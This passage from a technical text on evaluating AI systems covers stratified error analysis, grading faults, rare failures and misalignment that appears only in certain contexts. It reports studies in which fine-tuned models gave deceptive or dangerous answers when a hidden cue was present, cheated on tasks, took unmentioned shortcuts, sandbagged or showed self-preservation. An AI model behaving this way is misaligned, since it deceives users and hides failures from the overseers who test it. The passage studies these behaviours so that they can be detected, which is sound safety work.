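The effect is small, and kappa is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because kappa can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if they are no closer to people's answers. When Huang and Lee averaged over the positions of party in the prompt, Claude's worse fit to the population remained significant after their correction for multiple comparisons, but its squared error also rose slightly. With party last, as in the table, Claude's average error for individuals fell by 0.044 categories, but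 neither that improvement nor the worse population fit was quite significant after the correction. Most of the clear changes in population fit across the study were improvements, so the conflict is possible but not typical.

The population estimates were also less stable over time than the predictions for individuals. Huang and Lee repeated the casual and formal prompts one to two months later, using the same model names. Kappa never changed by more than 0.043. But with the casual prompt, on a five-category question about whether vaccines are safe, the distance between the simulated and real distributions fell by 0.085 for GPT-5.4-mini and rose by 0.044 for Claude. Huang and Lee could not tell whether the providers had updated the models or the answers varied between runs. A researcher who relies on simulated totals would need to check them again after an update, even if the predictions for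 individuals seem as good as before.

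## Finding the groups in which failures gather

Evaluators can group cases by features of the request as well as by user. A system may do badly on requests in one language, on one topic or above a certain difficulty, whoever sends them. Statisticians use the word "stratum" for a group of cases that share a stated feature. To find the strata where a system often fails, an evaluator has to choose groups well, collect enough cases from each, and check by hand that the failures are real.

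### A weak group inside a good score

Suppose a travel company's assistant answers 1,000 requests, 50 of which concern bookings that two customers share:

| Requests | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 912 of 950 | 96% | 95% to 97% |
| Shared bookings | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| All | 932 of 1,000 | 93.2% | 91% to 95% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small groups than the simple margin of error. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96:

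interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Shared bookings make up 5% of the requests but 30 of the 68 failures. The confidence interval for their accuracy is wide, but even its upper end is far below 96%, so 50 cases are enough to show a serious problem. But if a fix raised their accuracy from 40% to 55%, a second sample of 50 would probably be too small to show a clear improvement, because the margin of error for the difference is about 19 points.

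### A procedure for stratified error analysis

1. Write down the strata before looking at any results.
2. Draw a fixed number of cases from each stratum.
3. Read the failures by hand, along with a sample of the passes.
4. For each failure, decide whether the system, the grader or the task was at fault.
5. Name the types of error, define each one in writing, and have two people label the same cases independently.
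6. Count the types in each stratum, and report the intervals.
7. If a new group emerges during the reading, test it on fresh cases.

The second step matters because a random sample of 200 requests would contain only about ten shared bookings. The evaluator could instead draw 100 shared bookings and 100 ordinary requests. To calculate the overall score, the evaluator would then have to weight each group by its real share, which gives 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 40% = 93.2%. Without the weights, the score would be 68%. This design gives ten times as many shared bookings, while the overall score's margin of error grows only from 3.5 to 3.7 percentage points.

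*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for how to read failed cases. It studies agents that operate websites and desktop software by clicking and typing, and re-examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The researchers first removed the runs where the agent was not at fault. They then labelled each of the 122 remaining failures by the earliest error that made the run fail, because later errors are often only consequences of that one.

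The most common failure, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page stayed the same. Planning errors, including ignored instructions, accounted for 43 failures. Only 17 came from errors in carrying out a plan, such as clicking the wrong control, so improving click accuracy would have left most failures in place.

Such counts are less precise than they look. Two language models that labelled every run agreed fairly well on whether a failure was genuine but only moderately on its cause (kappa 0.41). The counts also depend on the records available, since the two models found only about half as many wrongly rejected successes when Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots.

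### False alarms when there are many groups

Testing 40 strata at the 5% level produces about two false alarms on average, even if the system is equally good on all of them. Suppose each stratum has 50 cases and a true accuracy of 93.2%. By chance, about two of the 40 will score 86% or lower, and slightly more than half the time the worst will score 84% or lower. Someone who reads only about the worst stratum will mistake this chance variation for a real weakness in the system.

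The corrections for testing many users also apply to testing many groups. The low score on shared bookings would remain significant after any of them, since a group with a true accuracy of 93.2% would essentially never get only 20 of 50 right. A score of 86% would not remain significant after correction.

Shrinkage, the method for pooling users in the previous section, also reduces the exaggeration in the strata's scores:

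estimate = overall score + w × (stratum's score − overall score)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across strata, and s² is the variance of a single result, about 0.063 in this example. If τ is five points, w is 0.66 for a stratum with 50 cases, and a score of 86% becomes 88.4%. With 500 cases, w is 0.95 and the same score becomes 86.3%. For an extreme group such as shared bookings, the formula would raise the score from 40% to 58%, above the upper end of its interval, so the evaluator should also report the original score.

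The simplest protection against false alarms is to retest the flagged groups on new data. If the evaluator retests the two false alarms at the 5% level, only about 0.1 of them will be flagged again on average. But a retest will also miss some real weaknesses. A group whose true accuracy is 86% would score above the 86% cutoff on 50 new cases about 44% of the time.

The problem grows when evaluators combine features, such as age with income and region. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested methods for finding combinations of personal attributes that a model treats differently. In its 150 artificial datasets, each attribute kept its separate effect, but combinations had no extra effect. A standard method still flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups in each dataset. The paper's own test, which compares each subgroup with the sum of its attributes' separate effects, flagged an average of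 0.09. When the researchers added combined effects, the paper's test found 84% of them and the standard method found 32%. The paper's test was less reliable on answers rounded to a survey scale, where it raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The most dangerous group may be one that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their main example was a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest x-rays. They measured how well it distinguished x-rays with the condition from those without it.

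| X-rays with pneumothorax | Discrimination | Share of positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A drain was visible in 80% of the test x-rays with pneumothorax, so the model could score well largely by recognizing drains. The overall score therefore came mostly from patients who had already been treated and were usually out of danger. The model was needed most for untreated patients, who can die of the condition.

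The researchers found weak groups in three ways. A radiologist discovered the problem with drains by reading the model's errors and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. In another dataset, the radiologist labelled types of hip fracture in advance. The model found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. These rates imply that cervical fractures, 13% of the total, accounted for about seven of the 12 misses.

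The third method was to sort the images into clusters with an algorithm and then compare the clusters' error rates. In the low-error cluster, 84% of the chest x-rays showed drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. For limb x-rays, the clusters barely separated the groups the radiologist knew to be different.

### Fixed groups and discovered groups

Groups chosen in advance are easy to interpret and to compare between releases. Language, topic, difficulty and type of user are sensible starting points. Grouping by topic would have been useful for the Qwen update described earlier, in which law was the only one of four subjects with a net loss. But an evaluator can choose only groups that someone has thought of and recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that in medical imaging, the clinically important groups do not always match the information developers have about each image.

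Automatic discovery, which researchers also call slice finding, searches for weak groups without a list. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, describe a method for language models:

1. Ask a language model to describe the ability that each benchmark question tests, without mentioning the question's content.
2. Convert each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers.
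3. Divide the questions into clusters of similar descriptions, choosing the number of clusters that separates them best. Divide each cluster again in the same way, until the result is a tree with single questions at its ends.
4. Working from the ends upwards, ask a language model to summarize the descriptions in each branch.
5. Starting from the top, use a binomial test to check whether the tested model's accuracy in each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold, such as 60%.
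6. Report a weak branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise, look further down.

The last step keeps the method from reporting a weakness in all of algebra when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the old model GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that required using trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

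Other methods add human annotation or stricter statistics. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) has an annotator confirm whether selected errors belong to the same group. In a test on detecting toxic comments, its best methods were competitive on several groups while using only 2–10% of the membership labels. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) argues that finding a pattern of behaviour is a different task from finding single examples, and that researchers should judge methods by the share of reported patterns that are false.

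Controlling false discoveries does not help find failures that the test prompts never trigger. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that limits false discoveries when comparing a model before and after a change, but warns that the method may miss rare failures because it examines typical answers to a fixed set of prompts.

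The number of groups that an algorithm reports is hard to interpret, because clustering can produce more groups just because there are more failures to divide. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864, and concluded that weaker models fail in more varied ways. The larger number of failures could also explain this correlation.

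### How often discovered groups hold up

Zeng and colleagues did not correct their binomial tests for the number of branches, so some of the weaknesses they report could be due to chance. As a check, they sorted new questions into the existing branches. Accuracy on new questions in the weak branches was generally below the threshold, even when the questions came from a different benchmark. This is good evidence that the weak branches are weak as a group, but it does not show what share of them were also weak on the new questions. Most of the models they tested were small, and all are now old.

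An older study of image recognition checked groups individually. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students sets of images from two discovery algorithms. The students described where they thought the model did badly, for example on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that type of object.

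| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino (discovery algorithm) | 73% |
| PlaneSpot (discovery algorithm) | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was clearly better than showing people random errors. A description that fitted most of the images in a set was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms look for errors, so they can collect a group's failures and leave out its successes. A set of photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong looks convincing even if the model recognizes most broccoli on pizza. Three people who saw the same set also agreed on a description only a quarter of the time.

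More recently, *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measured how often a search for groups of language model failures finds groups that do not exist. The paper kept the descriptions of each question but shuffled the errors, so any link between them was false. The search compares real descriptions with decoys that have no link to the errors. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, it still reported at least one false group in 22.6% of trials with 100 decoys. Requiring confirmation on separate data reduced this to 8.4%, and also using 1,000 decoys reduced it to 3.7%. But the paper found that, under its rules, the search could not reliably report small real differences, even with more data.

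### Unequal performance across user groups

Measuring how well a model serves different kinds of people requires enough cases from each group. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on models that simulate survey respondents, warns that 30 people from a subgroup are too few for a strong conclusion either way. If a model is right about 12 of 30 people, for example, its true accuracy could be from 25% to 58%. The paper predicts the worst results for groups with little training data, such as older people, people with low incomes and speakers of less represented languages.

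*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to predict how members of US demographic groups had judged the safety of conversations. The model's error rose steadily as the groups became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women, and generally rose as racial groups became less common. A company that used these predictions in place of real people's views would therefore make its largest mistakes about specific or less common groups, whose members it was also least likely to have asked.

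This study measures how well a model predicts people's views, which may differ from how well it answers their questions. *LLM GerryMandering* comes closer to measuring unequal treatment. It found that in 12 of 13 open models, caste and class together changed the answers in a way that their separate effects did not explain. Different answers are not always worse, so an evaluator has to grade the answers to a group's requests to find out whether that group gets worse service. The evaluator can then also use these labelled answers for multicalibration.

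### Difficulty as a stratum

An evaluator who sorts questions by difficulty must not use the tested model's own failures to define "hard". Its accuracy on the hard questions would then be zero by construction. Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty from the results of many models instead, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty bᵢ:

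chance that model j solves question i = 1 / (1 + e^(bᵢ − θⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. Estimating difficulty this way is fairer than using the share of models that fail a question, because a failure by a strong model is better evidence of difficulty than a failure by a weak one.

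The mix of difficulties can decide which model comes out ahead:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Benchmark with 10% hard | Real use with 50% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 98% | 40% | 92.2% | 69% |
| Model Y | 94% | 60% | 90.6% | 77% |

Model X scores higher on the benchmark, but model Y is the better choice for a company if half of its requests are hard. This differs from Simpson's paradox, in which one system is better in every group. Sun and colleagues prove that the ranking cannot reverse in this way if the benchmark's mix of difficulties is close enough to that of the intended use, relative to the gap between the models. They did not know the intended use, so they took an even spread of difficulties as the default, and ten of the 25 benchmarks they examined were far from it.

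As discussed in the first section, a benchmark can miss a model's gains or losses if it has no questions in part of the difficulty range. In eight of the 25 benchmarks, the widest gap between neighbouring questions covered at least a tenth of the range from easiest to hardest. The gaps were widest in small tests. The 2024 edition of the mathematics competition AIME has 30 questions, and its five widest gaps together covered half the range. But HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, also had a gap covering 16.5% of its range.

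To fill such gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions, estimated the difficulty of each new version from other models' answers, and kept those closest to the middle of a gap. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of each benchmark's three widest gaps by 21–39%. People still had to review the new questions, because a rewritten question can have a wrong answer.

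### When the grader is at fault

A model can look weak on some groups only because of how its answers were graded. When Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on requests about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer weaker models that complied over GPT-4, which refused. Training GPT-4 to rank higher on these requests would have made it less safe.

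Of the 150 failures that Dong and colleagues examined, 15.3% were not the agent's fault. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the automatic checker rejected its work, and in seven the task was impossible. One impossible task was to report the battery percentage on a machine with no battery data. The share of such cases ranged from none of 24 failures on a benchmark of office workflows to five of 23 on each of two web benchmarks, but these samples are too small to rank the benchmarks.

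Grading errors cause a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key, and every model is marked wrong on them. Those keys cause about 12% of the apparent failures for a model that solves 60% of the other questions, and about 72% for a model that solves 98% of them.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research calculations in physics. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of the disputed answers proved right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Each mistake in the key would have lowered its score by two percentage points. The researchers also found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, and changed the grading to allow for each convention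 the agents had used.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key used the equivalent form √6P/18.

The physicists' corrected scores need care, because on four of the benchmarks they checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and dropped the faulty ones. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, they dropped 86 of 202, and Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Dropping 86 questions on which Sol scored zero would by itself raise its score to about 82%. The result shows that those questions were not a fair test, but it doesn't show that Sol can solve corrected versions of them. The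 evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics, is stronger because the physicists repaired 29 problems and dropped only one. Sol's score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Disagreement between models and the answer key can help an evaluator decide what to check, but it does not prove that the key is wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used such disagreement to flag questions in cybersecurity benchmarks. An automatic search for evidence found a wrong key in 238 of the 998 flagged questions it checked, and no fault in 653.

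The software that reads the answers can cause much larger errors. In the same study, one benchmark stopped a model's output at the first line break, before Qwen3.6 had finished reasoning, so it returned nothing. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. Audits can contain similar faults. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that their own software could read only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA and had counted the rest as wrong.

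Checking only failures biases the result in the system's favour, because corrections can then only raise its score. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check any passes. Suppose the travel company finds that its assistant was right in ten of the 30 failures on shared bookings. The group's accuracy then rises from 40% to 60%. If the company also reads the 20 passes and finds that five were wrong, the accuracy falls to 50%.

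## Misaligned behaviour that appears only in certain contexts

Conditional misalignment is misaligned behaviour, such as deception or harmful advice, that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. A safety test will miss it if none of the prompts contain those cues, however many prompts there are. Evaluators can list topics, languages and types of user before a test, but the cue may be a detail that nobody thought to list, such as the answer format a user requests.

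### How the mix of prompts sets the score

Let w be the share of prompts that come from one context, and r the rate of misaligned answers in that context. The overall rate is a weighted sum over all contexts:

overall rate = Σ w × r

Imagine a model that gives misaligned answers to 0.2% of ordinary prompts and to 20% of prompts that ask for the answer as computer code:

| Source of the prompts | Share with the cue | Calculation | Overall rate |
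|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test with ordinary questions | 0% | 1 × 0.2% | 0.2% |
| General chat service | 1% | 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 20% | 0.4% |
| Programming tool | 50% | 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 20% | 10.1% |

If a company accepts at most 0.5%, the model passes in the first two rows and exceeds the limit twentyfold in the third.

Someone who knows the cue and wants to misuse the model can put it in every prompt, which raises the rate of misaligned behaviour to 20%, but a cue that never occurs in use does no harm. An overall rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated mix of prompts. If evaluators report the rate in each context, readers can work out the overall rate for their own mix.

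### Harmless data can hide the effect of bad data

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples of insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix harmless examples into the training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove the problem or only make it harder to see.

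In their main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each from three to six separately trained copies. They asked every question both by itself and after an instruction to fill in a code template and return the answer as a Python string.

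| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, up to 90% bad data | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| With the coding cue, 20% bad data | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the coding cue, 90% bad data | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Someone who used only the standard questions would conclude that the harmless data had worked. But with the cue, GPT-4o was nearly as misaligned at 20% bad data as at 90%. Other coding-related cues, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, also raised the rate of misalignment.

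The average over the eight questions also hid differences between them. As the share of bad data grew, the average rate with the cue rose steadily, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others it stayed low and then jumped. One question that moved against the trend was an offer to grant GPT-4o a single wish. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies at three of the shares, and the 95% intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though they had eight questions and several mixes in which to find one like it. A developer who removes some of the bad data could lower the average rate and still make the answers to one question worse.

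Another experiment used fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient as the bad examples and safe recipes without fish as the good ones. It then tested the models on pairs of questions that differed by a few words. With 20% bad recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip and to none from someone bored on a road trip. When asked how to make a quick profit "in the maritime industry", it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, but it gave none when asked the general version of the question. The main text reports no misaligned answers to general questions at any mix, but the appendix shows some for GPT-4.1 even at 10% bad recipes, so general questions did reveal some of that model's misalignment.

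### Two other remedies

Developers can also train a model on harmless data after the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers was near zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the coding cue, about ten times as high. Three copies of the model answered eight questions 100 times each, so out of 2,400 answers per context, roughly ten were misaligned with the cue and one without it. This is much weaker evidence than the 22.3% above, and the low rate suggests that the later training removed most of the problem. But the remaining failures were concentrated in two of the eight questions. If those two accounted for all of them, their average rate was about 1.6%, four times the overall figure.

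A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model does not learn to do it unasked. In one test, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in a particular format. With inoculation, nine of ten models almost never did so, and the researchers excluded the tenth. When the researchers put the training instruction back into the prompt, those nine called themselves Hitler in close to 100% of answers.

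Less similar instructions could also trigger the behaviour, including one to be funny when roleplaying. With that instruction, some copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, so an average over copies would describe few of them. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the behaviour in every copy, and only prompts very close to that instruction brought it back.

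### Limits of the evidence

These experiments are artificial. The researchers chose the bad data, so they knew which cues to try, and the bad data made up a far larger share of the training set than a developer would probably include by accident. Most tests used only eight questions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old. The researchers also did not test full reinforcement learning, a method developers use heavily, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

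The effect also varied between models. When the training prompts requested insecure code for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions with a similar educational cue, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced the effect of an inoculation instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect.

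Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study of more realistic training, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Later safety training on chat removed the resulting misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. Evaluators can find a failure like this without guessing an obscure cue, because any developer can list chat and agent work as contexts to test.

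### A test with matched prompts

1. List the contexts to test. Sources include the training data, the product's own instructions, common answer formats and tasks that use tools.
2. Write each question in two versions that differ only in the cue.
3. Give the same pairs to a comparison model, such as the version from before the suspect training.
4. Collect equally many answers to each version, and grade them by a rule fixed in advance. Count refusals and incoherent answers separately.
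5. Report the rate for every question in every context, with the largest gap beside the mean.
6. Repeat the largest gaps with fresh answers, and try the same cue on new questions.

In the second step, the cue can change the setting but must not change what counts as a good answer. This condition is looser than that of a paraphrase test, which requires equal meaning. Some of the fish questions change too much. Being "ruler of all fish and the world's oceans" is a different job from ruling the world, so any model might answer differently. The comparison model in the third step will reveal this, because it will show a similar gap if the question itself is the cause.

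Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, use a stricter comparison. For 12 of their 13 sets of bad training data, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, so any difference between the two models comes from the answers and not from the data's topic or format. The models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

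Refusals need to be counted separately because the misalignment rate depends on whether the denominator includes them. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and gives ten misaligned answers, its rate is 10% of all responses but 25% of the requests it answered. A cue that makes the model refuse less often can raise the rate across all responses without changing the rate among answered requests. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as good behaviour when the request is dangerous, and exclude it when the question has a correct answer.

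The grader can also miss misbehaviour that the model doesn't mention. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which mentions of shortcuts in the model's written reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An invented example shows what the fifth step adds:

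| Question | Without the cue | With the cue | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| C | 1% | 0% | −1 |
| D | 0% | 23% | 23 |
| Mean | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 |

The mean gap of 5.5 points comes entirely from question D, though a mild effect on every question could produce the same mean. A developer who sees the table would start by reading the answers to D, but might retrain the whole model if they saw only the mean.

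As with the worst score among many strata, chance inflates the largest of many gaps, which is why the sixth step retests it.

Results by type of behaviour are also useful. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of the 13 datasets, then measured eight types of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. But they trained only one copy for each combination of model and dataset, and some of these differences may be due to chance in training, given how much separately trained copies varied in the Hitler test.

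No list of contexts is complete. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know the bad training data is unlikely to guess its cues, and that trying every possible cue may be impractical. Replaying real conversations helps because they contain cues that users actually produce. But the evaluator still has to sort the results by context, because failures triggered by a rare cue will barely change the overall average.

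### When raters disagree

A model's score also depends on who judges its answers. Two answers can have the same average rating on a scale from 1 to 5 but very different support:

| | Ratings from 100 people | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 100 fours | 4.0 | 0% |
| Answer B | 75 fives and 25 ones | 4.0 | 25% |

If the 25 people belong to one community, most of that community may find answer B unacceptable. The two answers still have the same average score. A majority vote approves both, and a rule that discards cases with low agreement removes B from the data.

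Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers routinely lose legitimate disagreement through averaging, voting and filtering. In their view, people affected by an answer can reasonably hold different values, so their disagreement is information and not only error. These methods turn the disagreement into an apparent consensus, and developers then train and test models against that consensus even though it may match no real group's view. The same loss occurs when one score combines several goals, because a very helpful answer can offset a serious breach of privacy.

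They support the argument with a pilot test of 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disputed values or missing information. Four models recognized the difficulty and handled it suitably in only 13.7% of their 364 responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The researchers wrote the prompts to expose such failures and call the pilot a demonstration, so the figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The results suggest that models often miss a conflict, but the pilot did not test whether averaging raters' judgments caused this.

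The argument about averaging doesn't depend on the pilot, because the table above already shows that an average can hide a divided response. It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement in real data is legitimate. Careless ratings and unclear instructions also produce disagreement, and averaging is a good way to reduce those errors. To check, an evaluator can ask people to rate some answers twice. If each person's ratings are stable but the groups differ, the disagreement is legitimate and the evaluator should report each group's ratings. If people often contradict themselves, the rating instructions probably need work first.

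Even when disagreement is stable, not every group is entitled to a veto. Bao and colleagues limit legitimate stakeholders to groups that a decision materially affects, for example in their rights, welfare or responsibilities. They also accept that hard limits on safety, law and privacy come first. A developer may still have to choose one answer for everyone, but can do so knowing which groups object.

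### The evidence for a general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden (2026) found in *Pressure Reveals Character* that models that behaved well in one way usually behaved well in others. A single score loses less information when this is true. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction. Many scenarios ran over several turns, and a language model graded the results from 1 to 5.

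Petrova and Burden found that 95.3% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum explained 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%. They call the first a general alignment factor, by analogy with general intelligence in psychology.

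This is useful evidence in favour of an overall score. If a new model does badly on most of the 37 behaviours, a company can expect it to do badly on a similar behaviour that nobody has tested. How reliable this expectation is depends on the behaviour's loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the differences between models that the factor explains:

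| Behaviour | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Sandbagging (hiding abilities) | 0.232 | 5% |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

The general factor is thus nearly useless for predicting sandbagging and self-preservation, two behaviours that matter a great deal for safety. It fails for sandbagging partly because almost every model scored close to 5, leaving few differences to explain. For self-preservation, the loading of −0.113 is too close to zero, with only 24 models, to show a relationship in either direction. Petrova and Burden read the negative loading as a sign that better-aligned models show less self-preservation, but 5 is the best score on their scale, so a negative loading would suggest the opposite.

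The factor itself is also uncertain. There were fewer models than behaviours, and several models came from the same developer, so they were not independent. All the scenarios were in English. In the 19 models with a measure of general capability, the factor correlated with that measure at 0.72, so about half of its variation overlaps with capability. Petrova and Burden note that developers may simply apply similar training to many behaviours at once.

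Rater disagreement affects this benchmark too. To check the automatic grader, Petrova and Burden compared its scores with the average ratings of five human raters per scenario. The correlation was 0.84, but the raters disagreed far more about borderline cases than about clear failures. The high correlation therefore doesn't show whose judgment the grader follows when raters are divided.

Even a strong general factor cannot show how a model will behave in a particular context, because the factor describes differences between models. If a cue lowered every model's score by one point, the correlations and loadings would stay the same. A model can also have a high overall score and a clear weakness. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first overall and averaged 4.88 on safety, but only 4.03 on robustness to adversarial prompts. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models.

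Prediction is harder still for a single scenario. Each behaviour's score averages about 24 scenarios, and averaging removes much of what is particular to each one. If every pair of scenarios had a correlation of only ρ, the correlation between two averages of 24 scenarios would be:

24ρ / (1 + 23ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, this gives 0.56, slightly more than the average correlation that Petrova and Burden found. The general factor would then explain only about 5% of the differences between models on any one scenario. The true share is probably higher, because scenarios about the same behaviour are likely to be more alike than scenarios about different ones. Petrova and Burden have published the scores for every scenario, so other researchers can measure it.

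A company can therefore use a general score to shortlist models, but it still needs matched tests in the contexts where it will use them. It should repeat those tests after any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can add failures that a general score does not show.

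## Rare and severe failures in safety evaluations

Matched tests can find failures that are common in some context. Other failures are rare everywhere, and a test of ordinary size will probably contain none of them. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 3,000 test prompts, its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.1%. At 0.1%, ten million similar conversations would contain 10,000 failures.

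### What a clean test supports

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from real use, and the model fails on a share p of all such prompts. The chance of a test with no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

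p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a simpler form of the bound given earlier for a system that succeeds on every attempt at one case.

| Prompts without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures allowed in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true failure rate may be far lower. One failure in 3,000 prompts raises the bound only from 0.10% to 0.16%.

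Testing alone falls far short of verifying the strictest safety standards, such as those in aviation. US regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the aviation target only as an analogy, because AI developers lack the accident records and stable conditions needed to make such a number meaningful. Navaie recommends adopting the underlying principle of demanding stronger evidence where a failure would be worse or harder to undo. Nuclear regulators, for example, require backup systems and continuous checks of the assumptions behind a safety claim.

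### When the true bound is higher

The rule of three assumes independent results. An evaluator might reach 3,000 prompts by writing ten versions of each of 300 requests. If all ten versions of a request always pass or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent results, and the bound is 1%. For partial dependence, a common approximation divides the number of prompts by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

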